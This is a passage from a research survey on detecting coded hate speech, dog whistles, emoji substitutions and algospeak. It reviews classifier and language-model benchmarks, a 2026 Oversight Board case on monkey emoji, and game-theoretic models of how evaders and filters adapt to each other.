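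Each program analyzes hundreds of thousands of posts and produces a list of suspicious words, but does not classify individual messages. The list will not include a word that a few people adopted last week. Once "joe" is on the list, someone still has to decide whether it refers to a drink in a particular message.

### Recognising dog whistles

In September 2016, users of a politics board on the website 4chan responded to Google's announcement of software for detecting trolling by proposing to replace racial slurs with the names of technology companies. According to *Kek, Cucks, and God Emperor Trump* (2016), this campaign, "Operation Google", got a lot of press attention but had much more effect on the board itself than on Twitter.

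Magu, Joshi and Luo (2017), in *Detecting the Hate Code on Social Media*, collected tweets containing the known code words and labelled 1,999 of them, about half as hateful. They trained a classifier on which words each tweet contained, ignoring word order. It had a recall of 83% and a false-positive rate of 25%. Those rates are respectable on a balanced set, but most people who mention Skype are talking about calls. If one in ten of the tweets were hateful, only 27% of those the classifier flagged would be. One tweet labelled harmless used four of the code words to warn racists that everyone now understood the code, which is hard to recognise from a list of the tweet's words.

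Magu and colleagues began with a list of code words and left the discovery of new ones to later work. When they looked at the users their classifier had flagged most often, they found no new terms.

Mendelsohn and colleagues compiled a much longer list, a glossary of 340 dog whistles with their meanings, sources and examples. They showed that Perspective gave hateful sentences lower toxicity scores when a dog whistle replaced the name of the group. They also tested GPT-3, a language model from 2020, on the terms. It gave the hidden meaning in 8.5% of answers when the prompt only asked what a term meant, and in 54.3% when the prompt defined dog whistles and asked what the term "secretly" meant. The plain question therefore brought out only a small part of the information the model had. GPT-3 did better on the language of politicians (56.0% over all prompts) than on internet slang (29.4%).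 When the researchers asked for a list of dog whistles without naming any themselves, it produced 69.4% of the glossary's political terms but only 12.9% of the online ones.

Kruk and colleagues tested whether models could tell if a sentence contains a dog whistle and, if so, identify and define it. They used 100 sentences, half of which contained a dog whistle. The best model, an early version of Google's Gemini, correctly judged whether a dog whistle was present in 86.7% of sentences. Its accuracy fell to 75.5% when it also had to name the expression, and to 73.5% when it had to define it as well. Crowd workers, who chose from a list of options, scored 66.8%, 49.0% and 47.3%.

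For the narrower question, Kruk and colleagues gave GPT-4 a term and its coded meaning, and asked which of about ten sentences used it that way. They repeated the question several times and kept only the answers that never changed. In a test on 124 examples, up to 96.2% of the sentences it marked as coded really were. This precision was lower, at 85.3%, when the researchers checked 400 examples from the finished dataset. In about 16 of the errors, the writer was using the word as a code, but with a meaning that was not in the glossary. Many of the remaining errors were sentences that referred to the coded meaning to criticise it. The method also reduces recall, because it discards every sentence on which the model's answers vary.

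#### Known and unknown codes

Models seem to recognise coded terms fairly well when given their meaning. *IYKYK* (De Kock, Talat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could work out the meaning themselves. It used words from a forum for incels, a misogynist community, and from the white supremacist forum Stormfront. Llama 3.3 correctly defined 44.7% of the incel terms without examples, and 90.3% when given instructions and ten posts that used the word.

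This result is encouraging for identification, but the researchers had already chosen the words and gathered the posts. Incel slang is also unusually regular, since 570 of the 1,401 terms contain one of seven recurring word parts. A reader who knows the parts can often guess what a term means, which is impossible with an ordinary word that has acquired a second meaning. Deciding which words were in-group language was harder. On 3,050 candidates per forum that a statistical program had picked out as likely, the best F1 was 80.0% for the incel forum and 64.4% for Stormfront. Giving the models example posts raised recall but lowered precision.

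Tests like these probably overstate how well models handle new codes. A glossary of dog whistles can contain only those that outsiders have noticed, so tests built from it leave out the rest. A language model may also have read the articles that exposed the known ones, which Mendelsohn and colleagues suggest as one explanation of GPT-3's answers. If an unnoticed dog whistle appears in a test sentence by accident, the annotators will label the sentence harmless, and a model that caught it would be marked wrong.

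### How recent models do

*Beyond Surface Forms* (Firoozfar, Abolhasani et al., 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 on 2,000 posts from TikTok and Bluesky. Two annotators had judged from context whether each post contained coded language, which could be altered spellings, emoji or ordinary words. About 45% did, so a program that always answered "no" would be right about 55% of the time. With a general prompt and four examples, the models classified 79–82% of posts correctly. Adding a description of eleven ways people hide meanings raised this to 83–84%.

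Finding the coded expression within the post was harder. GPT-5.4 found 48% of the expressions with the general prompt and 62% with the added description, and no model found more than 66%. Four older descriptions of coded language, each covering only some of the methods, sometimes made the models perform worse than they did with no description.

Firoozfar and colleagues also trained two conventional classifiers and tested them on posts they had collected with search terms absent from the training posts. Both classified about 68% of the test posts correctly. This is a fair test of how the classifiers handle codes that are new to them. The language models' training data was not restricted in this way, and it could have included the search terms that came from earlier studies. The language models' lead of more than ten points may therefore come partly from interpreting posts better and partly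 from having more of the codes in their training data.

People also use coded language about harmless subjects. *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (2026) studies Chinese online reviews that disguise the reviewer's opinion. Of the models it tested, Gemini 2.5 Flash found the most coded reviews but raised more false alarms. A small Qwen model had the highest precision, and DeepSeek-V3.2 had the best balance between finding coded reviews and avoiding false alarms.

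Antisemitic posts are a harder case because they mix slurs, codes and insinuation with news and political argument. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Antisemitism*, Patel, Mehta and Blackburn (2025) tested eight open models on 11,315 tweets. Annotators had labelled 17% of the tweets antisemitic under a widely used but disputed definition. Llama 3.1 70B, released in 2024, had the best F1, 0.66, after a majority vote over 30 runs. Some models often failed to give a usable label, including Gemma 12B, which failed on 15% of posts with all prompts pooled.

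The models flagged quotations, news reports and neutral opinions because they contained offensive terms or stereotypes. They also flagged a mistyped "likes" and a person's name because both resembled a slur. Adding examples to the written definition did not reliably help. A prompt that made the model consider whether the author was being sarcastic, spreading awareness or hostile to Jews overall did help. Most models may have done slightly better when the researchers removed the step that told them to compare the post with the definition. Knowing the code words would not have fixed most of these errors, since the models had detected the words but misclassified how the author was using them.

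### Hostility without a code word

Suppose a colleague writes, "Anything that wastes working time costs us all money. People queue at the coffee machine for half an hour every morning." The colleague doesn't ask for the machine's removal, but most readers will infer that it should go by supplying an unstated premise (the machine costs us money) and a familiar rule (what costs us money should go).

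*SoftHateBench* (Su, Inkpen and Japkowicz, 2026) tests whether moderation models recognise arguments of this kind when the target is a group of people. It contains 4,745 openly hateful posts and three machine-written versions of the hostile view behind each. The first version gives only a shared belief and a claim about the group, the second refers to the group indirectly, and the third also hides the hostility behind disclaimers and insinuation. The table shows the percentage that each system flagged. Its last row comes from a separate check of 500 cases, in which three annotators decided by majority vote whether a reader could infer a hostile view from the text.

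| | Open hate | Argument only | Group named indirectly | Hostility veiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 12 systems | 76.8 | 43.5 | 32.9 | 21.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 91.6 | 70.4 | 49.4 | 49.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 93.5 | 72.8 | 53.9 | 23.0 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 71.2 | 16.5 | 5.2 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3Guard-4B | 57.9 | 27.7 | 70.8 | 42.1 |
| Hostile view inferable, according to annotators | – | 85.0 | 76.0 | 64.0 |

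GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025, is good at recognising open hatred. *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (Becker, Jongen and colleagues, 2026) used it to label hate speech written by language models, and its recall was about 92% on both datasets. Its recall was almost the same on the open posts here, but it caught only half of the veiled versions.

GPT-5-mini's score of about 50% looks better when compared with the annotators' judgements. They could infer a hostile view from only 64% of the veiled texts, so a system that agreed with them perfectly would score about 64%, and GPT-5-mini's shortfall is closer to 14 points than to 50. This limit does not explain the results of the small guard models, since Llama Guard 3 1B flagged almost none of the veiled texts.

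The main test also contains no harmless texts, so a program that flagged everything would score 100%. This makes Qwen3Guard's results hard to interpret. It flagged more posts when they named the group indirectly than when they were openly hateful. It may be good at decoding indirect references, or it may just flag any unusual way of naming people.

To find out why the models failed, Su and colleagues added the unstated premise to the text. Qwen3-4B then flagged 92.4% of the veiled versions, up from 23.0%, and 94.2% when the researchers also added the rule. They conclude that models can recognise hostility but fail to reconstruct the reasoning that leads to it. The experiment only partly supports this, because the added premise says outright that the group does harm, which leaves the model less to infer.

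GPT-OSS-20B caught only 10.7% of the veiled texts, fewer than any of the three smaller general-purpose models tested with it. It often reasons before it answers, which might be expected to help it supply the missing premise. The hardest subjects were politics and social class, where a hostile argument can look like an ordinary complaint about policy.

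## Emoji that stand for words or change their meaning

An emoji can replace a word, as in "I can't stand 🥦", or a letter, such as the "o" in "dogs". It can also change the tone of a complete sentence. "My brother is cooking tonight" is neutral, but if it ends with 🤢, most readers will take it as an insult to his cooking. A friendly emoji can soften an insult, as in "Your singing is unbearable 😘", which might pass for a joke.

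Replacing letters with emoji is a form of respelling, and an emoji that replaces a word can work like a euphemism. The two changes of tone are harder for a word list to catch, because every word is written normally and people mostly use the emoji innocently.

### What the classifier receives

Some classifiers can't tell one emoji from another. *HATEMOJI* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) reports that BERT's tokenizer by default turns emoji into a token that means "unknown". "My brother is cooking tonight 🤢" and "My brother is cooking tonight 😋" then become the same input, so the classifier must label them the same way. If an emoji replaces the only word that names a target, the classifier can't distinguish hatred of a group of people from hatred of a food.

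Other tokenizers give an emoji its own token, but the classifier still has to learn from examples what the emoji does in a sentence. Kirk and colleagues examined two public collections of labelled tweets. Based on the percentages they reported, only about 100 of the 24,783 tweets in one collection, and about 700 of the 99,996 in the other, were hateful and contained an emoji.

A program can also translate each emoji into its official name, so that 😢 becomes "crying face". This doesn't seem to help much. In every round of Kirk and colleagues' experiments, a model that received the names did worse than one that received emoji as tokens, though the two models also differed in other ways. The name describes only the picture, so 🍑 becomes "peach" even when the writer means buttocks.

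### HatemojiCheck

Kirk and colleagues built HatemojiCheck, a test of 3,930 short English sentences. Of these, 2,126 are hateful and use emoji in one of seven ways, which the researchers chose after reading earlier studies and a sample of 3,295 tweets. They wrote templates and filled them in with six groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people and Muslims.

The other 1,804 sentences are contrasts, which differ from the hateful ones as little as possible. Some replace the group with a target that the definition of hate speech doesn't cover, as in "I hate 🍕". Some turn the hostility into support, and others remove the emoji or put it into words. Three annotators labelled every sentence, and the researchers replaced 119 that were ambiguous or unrealistic.

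The table compares Perspective's score for attacks on identity with two versions of a classifier. The first version was trained on a large amount of text with few emoji, and the second had three further rounds of training on emoji. Each cell gives two percentages, first the detector's recall and then the share of supportive contrasts that it correctly allowed.

| What the emoji does | Perspective | Text-trained classifier | After emoji training |
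|---|---|---|---|
| Replaces a threatening verb | 94 / 20 | 85 / 42 | 84 / 73 |
| Replaces the name of a group | 14 / 100 | 33 / 98 | 83 / 93 |
| Replaces an insulting description | 92 / 25 | 83 / 48 | 100 / 93 |
| Replaces two of these at once | 0 / 100 | 3 / 98 | 77 / 92 |
| Adds hostility to a neutral sentence | 73 / 47 | 69 / 55 | 87 / 75 |
| Adds a friendly tone to a hateful sentence | 93 / 44 | 100 / 88 | 89 / 93 |
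| Replaces letters or part of a word | 59 / 57 | 85 / 79 | 91 / 77 |

Perspective flagged 94% of the sentences with a threatening emoji (first row), but it still flagged 80% when a supportive emoji replaced the threatening one. Its flagging seems to have depended on the name of the group and not on the emoji. This would also explain the second row, where an emoji replaces the name and recall falls to 14%, compared with 98% when the same statements named the group in words.

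The overall scores don't show this. Perspective classified 69% of the sentences correctly, but 68% of all the sentences are hateful, so a program that flagged every sentence would have done about as well. The text-trained classifier got 78% right.

### Training on sentences that fooled the classifier

To improve the text-trained classifier, Kirk and colleagues asked ten trained annotators to write realistic sentences that contained at least one emoji and that the classifier would mislabel. The annotators also wrote a version of each sentence with the opposite label, changing either the emoji or a few words. The researchers then retrained the classifier and repeated the process with the new version. Three rounds produced 5,912 entries, half of them hateful.

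In the first round, the classifier misclassified more than 60% of the annotators' original sentences. That share fell by 24 percentage points in the second round and by one more point in the third. On test sentences held back from all three rounds, the first retraining, on about 2,000 entries, raised F1 from 0.49 to 0.77. F1 on those sentences did not improve after that. On sentences without emoji, it stayed at about 0.84.

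The classifier probably learned the simple substitutions quickly. In the first round, annotators often replaced a group's name with an emoji, but by the third round this no longer worked well, and they turned to irony and mockery. The share of entries that expressed hostility only by implication rose from 4% to 14%. By then, the annotators were testing the classifier on implied hostility, which is hard to detect with or without emoji.

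Accuracy on HatemojiCheck rose from 78% to 87–88%, but the retrained classifier still often flagged harmless sentences. The test includes neutral sentences such as "My new manager is …", completed with the name of a group, which count as hateful when a hostile emoji is added at the end. The classifier flagged 87% of the versions with a hostile emoji, but also 63% of those with no emoji. Every sentence in the new training data contained an emoji, so the classifier had no new examples showing that the same words are harmless without one.

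Kirk and colleagues also warn that a high score shows only that a model doesn't have the weaknesses they tested for. Their test sentences are short and simple, and a fixed test can't cover new uses of emoji.

### How language models do

Das, Pandey and Mukherjee (2023), in *Evaluating ChatGPT's Performance for Multilingual and Emoji-based Hate Speech Detection*, ran HatemojiCheck on GPT-3.5, the language model then behind ChatGPT. It had no special training on the test's sentences, but it flagged 97.5% of the hateful ones in which an emoji replaced the name of a group. It also responded to the emoji in the sentences about a new manager, as the percentages flagged show:

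| | Hostile emoji | No emoji | Friendly emoji |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 73 | 65 | 53 |
| Text-trained classifier | 69 | 52 | 45 |
| After emoji training | 87 | 63 | 25 |
| GPT-3.5 | 85 | 3 | 0 |

However, paying attention to emoji sometimes misled GPT-3.5. It flagged 99% of plainly hateful sentences without an emoji, but only 64% of hateful sentences that ended with a friendly one. Perspective flagged 93% in both cases because it ignored the emoji, which had made it fail elsewhere.

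GPT-3.5 also wrongly flagged about half of the sentences that objected to a slur spelled with emoji, and most of the threats against "bigots". Those flags on threats count as errors because bigots are not a protected group, though a platform might well want to remove a threat against anyone.

English sentences built from templates are an easy case. *ToxiCloakCN* (2024) found that leading language models struggled to detect offensive Chinese text in which emoji or homophones replaced the original words.

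Nobody seems to have published HatemojiCheck results for the newest models. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) tested four current models, including versions of DeepSeek and GLM, on HateCheck, the text-only test that Kirk and colleagues based HatemojiCheck on. A high score on HateCheck would not show that a model understands emoji. In 2021, before its emoji training, Kirk and colleagues' text-trained classifier got 96% of HateCheck right but only 78% of HatemojiCheck.

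Newer models probably do better than that classifier, since even GPT-3.5 handled most of the simple substitutions. Ambiguous emoji are harder. *EMODIS* (2025) tests whether models can use context to work out what an ambiguous emoji means. Several widely used models did significantly worse than people and often missed small differences in context that changed the meaning.

Giving a model the meaning of an emoji can help, as it does with slang. On the streaming site Twitch, viewers use small custom pictures called emotes, whose meanings depend on the community. *ToxiTwitch* (2026) found that information about the emotes reduced language models' false positives. The system it proposes combines features from a language model with a simple classifier. It takes about 60 milliseconds per message, which is fast enough for live chat, but its accuracy is only near 80%.

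### Few emoji are offensive in themselves

A list of bad emoji would be of limited use to a moderator, because an emoji's effect often depends on the message around it. For *The Hidden Language of Harm* (2025), Zhou, Xiao and colleagues collected 9,285 offensive tweets from 2019 and had GPT-4 label each emoji as offensive in itself, intensifying the offence, softening it, or unrelated to it. Few emoji were offensive in themselves, as the middle finger is. The most common emoji in the other three groups overlapped a good deal, so the same emoji could make one insult worse and another milder.

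The researchers then took emoji that were common in offensive tweets, sampled 1,000 tweets containing each one, and had GPT-4o label the tweets. They called an emoji "high frequency" if more than 30% of its tweets were offensive. Most of these emoji showed objects or animals that people use to dehumanise someone or suggest body parts. A filter that blocked every tweet containing an emoji at the 30% threshold would be wrong about 70% of the time.

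Zhou and colleagues also tested how much emoji contribute to a tweet's offensiveness. They had GPT-4o replace only the emoji it judged offensive or intensifying, and people rated the offensiveness of 200 tweets before and after on a scale from 1 to 5. The average fell from 3.00 to 2.58. Most of the improvement was in tweets that people had rated as mildly offensive, since tweets full of verbal abuse stay abusive when only the emoji change. Emoji therefore seem to matter most where the words are mild, which is also where a classifier that relies mainly on words has the least evidence of offence.

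The effect was largest for racial and ethnic offence, where the average rating fell by 0.94, while the rating for personal attacks hardly changed. The samples were small and rated from the point of view of users in the United States, but the results fit with what happened on Meta's platforms in 2025.

### Two posts with a monkey emoji

The Oversight Board reviews appeals against Meta's moderation decisions. Meta must follow the Board's rulings on individual posts but only has to respond to its recommendations. The Board's *Emojis Targeting Black People* (2026), published on 10 February, concerns two posts from May 2025.

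The first was a video that a user in Brazil posted on Facebook. It showed a scene from the film *The Hangover*, dubbed into Portuguese, in which two men argue over who owns a monkey. Text on the video labelled the men "Barcelona" and "Real Madrid", and other text referred to boys rising to prominence in Brazilian football. The caption was a single monkey emoji. The post had more than 22,000 views, and 12 people reported it.

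The second was a comment on Instagram. A user in Ireland had posted a video condemning an incident in which teenagers shouted a racist slur at a Black woman in the street. Another user replied that they did not support the message, hoped the situation would "blow up", and wanted to have "glorious fun" with all the monkeys out in the street, using a monkey emoji in place of the word "monkeys". The comment also contained laughing and praying emoji, and 62 people reported it.

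Meta's automated systems flagged both posts as possible hateful conduct but removed neither. A classifier judged that the Brazilian post broke no rule. In the Irish case, it could not confidently identify the language, which was English, so it took no action. The users' reports did not get priority for human review. When those users appealed, human reviewers left both posts up. Meta removed them in July 2025, after the Board chose the cases, and the Board later overturned the original decisions.

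#### The context each post needed

The Board examined 150 of the most popular public Facebook and Instagram posts that used a monkey emoji and found mostly animal videos, memes and pranks. When the emoji appeared in discussions of Black people, some users meant it as a racist insult, while others were describing racism they had encountered or joking about themselves.

In the Irish case, the comment's wording, "All the" followed by an emoji and "out in the street", suggests that the emoji stands for a group of people, much like the HatemojiCheck sentences in which an emoji replaces a group's name. To identify the group, a monitor has to connect the comment with the video above it, where the user describes the abuse of a Black woman in a street.

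To understand the Brazilian post, a monitor would need more than the caption, which contains only emoji. It would have to follow the scene, read the labels, and infer that the clubs are fighting over young players just as the men fight over the monkey. It would also need to know that many Brazilian players are Black and that football fans have repeatedly compared Black players, such as Real Madrid's Vinícius Júnior, to monkeys. HatemojiCheck has no sentences like this because the comparison is mostly in the pictures.

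Meta told the Board that its systems analyse the entire post and its key metadata, not just the caption. It also said that its classifiers prioritise explicit violations to avoid wrongful removals. This makes them more likely to miss a violation that depends on an ambiguous emoji.

The human reviewers also had the context, or could have looked for it. Meta instructs them to consider the main post and related comments, and its internal guidance lists the monkey emoji as a possible racist comparison. Meta blamed ambiguity, incomplete reviews, misapplied guidance and problems with its tools, but the Board thought the violations were clear. One of the tool problems sent the Brazilian post to a reviewer who did not know Portuguese. Reviewers need the right information in these cases, and they also have to use it.

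#### The recommendations and Meta's response

The Board made three new recommendations. It asked Meta to audit the data that trains its hateful-conduct classifiers and regularly add examples of emoji use in all languages, including new hateful uses. It asked the company to coordinate its work against hateful campaigns to protect people whom the posts target without naming them. It also asked Meta to actively monitor emoji abuse around major sporting events such as the 2026 World Cup. The Board repeated an earlier recommendation to give users a chance to reconsider and correct their own posts.

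Meta replied on 10 April 2026, in an update to its *Emojis Targeting Black People Bundle* (2025). It said it was "implementing in full" the first recommendation, explaining that its training data already includes hateful emoji in many languages and that it generally updates the data every day. The Board had asked for the detailed results of an audit, but Meta promised only to consider how to share "relevant insights" in a confidential update. The existing data had not prevented either mistake, so it is hard to tell from this reply what will change.

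Meta described the second recommendation as work it already does and said it would provide no further updates. It accepted the third in full. For large events, it sets up dedicated working groups and may search for violations before users report them. Such searches would be a change from its normal practice, because since January 2025 it has generally removed hateful conduct only after reports from users or trusted organisations.

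### Second opinions on flagged posts

Meta also told the Board that it now makes wider use of language models as a second check on enforcement decisions, mainly for content that its systems have already flagged for removal. It did not use them in the two monkey emoji cases.

Suppose 100 posts break a rule, and a classifier flags 60 of them along with 40 harmless posts. A language model then reviews the 100 flagged posts. If it confirms 95% of the correct flags and rejects three-quarters of the wrong ones, Meta removes 57 harmful posts and 10 harmless ones. The review spares 30 harmless posts and raises precision from 60% to 85%, but recall falls from 60% to 57%.

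As with OpenAI's sequence of filters, the second model never receives posts the first one missed, so even a perfect language model would leave the other 40 harmful posts online. A second opinion suits a company mainly worried about removing too much, which was Meta's stated concern. It would not have helped with either monkey emoji post unless something else had flagged it first.

The language model can catch posts the classifier missed only if it reviews some unflagged posts. Reviewing all of them would be expensive, but user reports could narrow the search. Users had reported the two posts a total of 74 times, so a rule that sent every reported post to a language model would have covered both. The model might still have misjudged them, as the human reviewers did.

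### Meta's plan to follow changing codes

In March, Meta (2026) announced plans to expand its use of language models and other "more advanced AI" for moderation over the next few years, using them across its apps wherever they consistently perform better than its current methods. It expects them to work in languages spoken by 98% of people online and to adapt to code words, emoji meanings and slang that change quickly or vary by region.

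That would address much of what went wrong with the monkey emoji, but Meta's evidence concerns other problems. In early tests, its systems stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught. They cut user reports about impersonation of the most impersonated celebrities by more than 80%. They also found twice as much prohibited sexual solicitation as human reviewers did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. These results are useful if they hold up, and the solicitation result could involve some coded language, but Meta did not report how the systems did on code words or emoji.

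Meta's companion page, *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), gives one example of the systems detecting such "nuances", in which they identified a fake shopping site from a real company's logo, unusually low prices and a suspicious web address. This required combining several clues, but none was a symbol whose meaning had changed. The page lists early results for scams, sexual solicitation and impersonation, but none for hateful conduct.

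In its April reply to the Board, Meta added that the older classifiers would keep working alongside the new systems and human reviewers for the time being. It will also train the classifiers on samples of content that the new systems have acted against. If a new system correctly identifies a hateful use of an emoji, a cheaper classifier can then learn to recognise it. The samples will not include posts that the new system misses, so the classifier would have to learn about those from user reports or human reviewers.

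## How evaders and filters adapt to each other

When a company retrains its classifier to recognise a new insult, the people who used the insult can switch to another. Language changes anyway, but these changes depend on the filter. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004), written with email spam in mind, describes this contest as a game between a filter and an evader who alters messages to get past it. Early spam filters worked well until spammers learned to add innocent words and break up suspicious ones with punctuation. Engineers then updated the filters to catch these tricks, and the spammers found others.

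### When a disguise pays

Suppose that getting a message past the filter is worth 10 to its sender, and that each alteration costs 3 in lost readers. If two alterations are enough, the sender pays 6 and comes out 4 ahead. Three would still leave a gain of 1. Four would cost 12, so a sender who needs four does better to leave the message alone and let the filter block it. In general, the sender changes a message x into x′ only if

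W(x, x′) < ΔU,

where W is the total cost of the changes and ΔU is what the sender gains if the message passes.

The number of changes needed depends on the filter. Dalvi and colleagues used naive Bayes, a simple classifier that was then standard for spam. It gives each word a weight, the logarithm of how many times more likely the word is in spam than in ordinary mail, and flags a message if the weights add up to more than a threshold. If a message is 5 points over the threshold and each change removes 3 points, the sender needs only two changes, and evasion is worthwhile. If each change removes only 1.5 points, the sender needs four and gives up.

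An operator can therefore stop many evaders with an imperfect filter, as long as beating it takes more effort than it is worth to them. The operator can increase that effort by making the threshold stricter, which also flags more innocent messages, or by choosing features that are hard for a sender to change.

### A filter that anticipates disguises

The operator can also work out what a sensible spammer would do and adjust the filter in advance. Let A(x) be the spammer's best version of x, which is x itself if no alteration is needed or worthwhile. When a message x′ arrives, the filter computes how likely spam is to end up in that form:

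P_A(x′ | spam) = Σ P(x | spam), summed over every x for which A(x) = x′.

An innocent-looking message is suspicious if spammers could easily have altered many spam messages to produce it. By the same reasoning, a message that looks like spam probably didn't come from a spammer if a spammer could easily have disguised it and nobody did.

Dalvi and colleagues tested this on 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. The simulated spammer gained 20 points for getting a message past the filter and lost 1 point for each word it added or replaced. In one variant, the penalty for adding a word depended on the word's length.

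| What the spammer does | Spam missed by the ordinary filter | Spam missed by the anticipating filter |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94 | – |
| Adds words | 481 | 93 |
| Adds words, paying by length | 477 | 94 |
| Replaces words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

Adding words got every spam message past the ordinary filter, but the filter that anticipated this did as well as if the spammer had changed nothing, and it wrongly flagged at most one legitimate message. Synonyms replace the suspicious words that added words leave in place. They got fewer messages past the ordinary filter, perhaps because many words have few synonyms, but they were harder to anticipate.

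These results are close to a best case for the filter. Each player knew the other's costs, and the spammer knew the weight of every word but assumed the filter had not adapted. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek called perfect knowledge of the filter unrealistic and studied how an evader could learn enough about a filter to get past it.

Dalvi and colleagues also let the spammer and the filter keep adapting to each other, with a spammer who could only add words. The two never reached a stable state, and the filter's performance alternated between two levels. The spammer added the most innocent-looking words, the filter learned to associate them with spam, and the spammer dropped them. Once those words had disappeared from spam, they looked innocent again, and the spammer went back to using them.

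This regular cycle may be peculiar to the experiment, in which the spammer always treated the filter as naive Bayes even after it had become more complicated. The researchers proved that a stable outcome exists in a simpler game, where each alteration either carries a penalty of one unit or is impossible, but left the general case open. Still, the cycle illustrates the danger of training a filter only on the latest messages, which can leave it vulnerable again to old tricks.

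### When the platform moves first

Social media users respond to rules that a platform has already set. Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Filtering for Content Moderation*, modelled a user who means to post x but has something to gain from pushing it towards a harmful trend, e. If the filter allows the altered post z, the user's payoff is

z·e − c‖z − x‖²,

where c is how much the user minds departing from the original. If the filter blocks the post, only the cost remains.

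On a single scale of how inflammatory a post is, with e = 1 and c = 0.5, every user posts something one unit more inflammatory than they meant if there is no filter. If the platform blocks everything above 2.5, a user who meant 2 and would have posted 3 stops at 2.5. A user who meant 3 tones the post down to 2.5, because the payoff of about 2.4 is better than the zero payoff of a blocked post. A user who meant 5 would get a negative payoff from toning the post down that far, so they leave it unchanged and the filter blocks it.

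Ahmadi and colleagues conclude that a platform can discourage exaggeration by setting its limit near where many posts lie. This stricter limit also blocks more speech, and finding the exact best compromise between discouraging exaggeration and allowing speech is computationally intractable in general, even for simple filters. They propose an approximation and test it on synthetic data.

In this model, a post that moves to the permitted side of the limit has become milder. A sender who uses algospeak instead lowers the filter's score while trying to keep the meaning. A platform could then see more posts just inside its limit and wrongly conclude that its users had calmed down.

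### What the audience can still understand

Dalvi and colleagues noted that a spammer will not alter an email so much that it no longer sells the product. For algospeak, the corresponding cost is that readers stop understanding. Jan Fillies, Ronald Robertson and Jeffrey Hancock measured this trade-off in *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*. If U(d) is the share of readers who understand a message with d alterations, and D(d) is the probability that a detector flags it, the sender wants the largest value of

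U(d) × (1 − D(d)).

The researchers expected both U and D to follow S-shaped curves that start high, fall steeply and level off near zero:

U(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(α(d − β))).

Here β is the number of alterations at which half the readers no longer understand, and α determines how steeply the curve falls. Readers who share more background with the sender can follow more alterations, so their β is higher.

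To estimate the curves, the researchers wrote 20 sentences of COVID-19 misinformation, each 10 to 15 words long, and confirmed that GPT-4o classified them all as misinformation. GPT-4o also listed the words that mattered most to each classification. A researcher then altered one to five words per sentence, starting with the most important, using each of seven strategies. This produced 700 items (20 sentences × 7 strategies × 5 numbers of altered words).

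Seven language models then did two tasks. For detection, each model judged three times whether a statement contained misinformation, and the majority verdict counted. For comprehension, each model tried to reconstruct the original words and succeeded if its result was at least 95% similar. The table gives the number of altered words at which GPT-4o-mini's fitted curves fall to half. The researchers tested at most five altered words, so "over 5" means the curve had not reached half by then.

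| Strategy | Detection | Comprehension |
|---|---|---|
| Code words | 2.7 | 0.85 |
| Emoji | 3.8 | 1.5 |
| Paraphrase | 4.4 | 0.76 |
| Abbreviations | 4.3 | 4.1 |
| Respelling that makes a new word | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| Respelling that makes no known word | over 5 | over 5 |
| Sound-alike spelling | over 5 | over 5 |

With code words, the model stopped understanding messages well before it stopped detecting misinformation. After a single substitution, it reconstructed the original in 40% of cases. On the fitted curves, U(d) × (1 − D(d)) never rises above about 3%, so almost no message would be both understood and missed. An appendix to the paper gives the point where detection fails as 3.7 code words instead of 2.7, which would make code words an even worse choice for the sender. Comprehension also failed first in the other six models, at 0.5 to 1.2 code words, while detection failed at 1.7 to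 2.7.

As with the euphemism "ice", a model can notice a problem without decoding the word, because the rest of the sentence still contains clues. For respellings that make a new word, detection instead failed before comprehension, but the gap was small and the comprehension curve fitted the data only moderately well.

As alterations increased, detection fell significantly in 42 of the 49 combinations of model and strategy, and comprehension fell significantly in 33.

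#### Models in place of readers

The study's main weakness is that it used language models instead of people as the audience. Real readers might know a code that the models had never seen, or fail to follow one that the models decoded easily. The researchers made up the code-word substitutions themselves, so no community had had time to learn them.

The comprehension task also had a much stricter standard than the detection task, since a model had to recover almost the exact wording rather than just the general idea. This probably explains the odd result that comprehension of paraphrases appears to fail before even one full alteration. A reader can understand a good paraphrase without guessing which words it replaced. The comprehension figures for code words and emoji may be too low for the same reason.

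*Breaking the boundaries* describes an experiment with one of the mildest disguises, replacing letters with look-alike digits. People responded faster to the word "MATERIAL" after very briefly seeing a version with such digits than after seeing a comparison string. This suggests that readers process these spellings almost automatically, which agrees with the models' results. Such processing doesn't help with code words, because their form gives no clue to the hidden meaning.

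The exact thresholds come from 20 English sentences on one subject, so they are unlikely to carry over to other material. The broader idea is more likely to hold, because a disguise that nobody understands is useless to someone who wants to reach the public. The need to be understood limits a sender less when the recipient is an AI model that can decode what most people cannot.

### Why fixed tests overstate robustness

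A developer usually tests a classifier on a fixed collection of labelled messages, but a person whose post disappears can reword it and try again. If a filter catches 90% of disguised messages and each attempt is independent, someone who tries ten times has a 65% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Real attempts are not independent, so the chance is higher for people who learn from each failure and lower for those who keep making the same mistake.

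Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019), in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, measured how much difference feedback makes. They asked some crowd workers to write offensive messages, and others to write offensive messages that a classifier would mark as safe. The second group could see whether they had succeeded. After each of three rounds, the researchers retrained the classifier on the successful messages.

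The original classifier had an F1 of 83.3 out of 100 on a standard test of Wikipedia comments and 0 on the messages that beat it. The zero follows from how the researchers chose the messages, so a comparison between two later classifiers is more informative:

| Test | Trained on ordinary offensive messages | Trained on messages that beat a classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary messages | 88.0 | 83.7 |
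| First round of evasive messages | 68.6 | 78.2 |
| Second round | 31.8 | 62.1 |
| Third round | 13.7 | 59.9 |

The first classifier performs better on ordinary messages but is nearly useless against third-round messages, even though the workers who wrote them were not trying to beat that particular classifier. About 18% of the ordinary offensive messages contained profanity, compared with 1.2% in the third round, where workers relied more on negation. Training on evasive messages made classifiers much better at catching them but lowered scores on ordinary messages by a few points.

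#### More rounds

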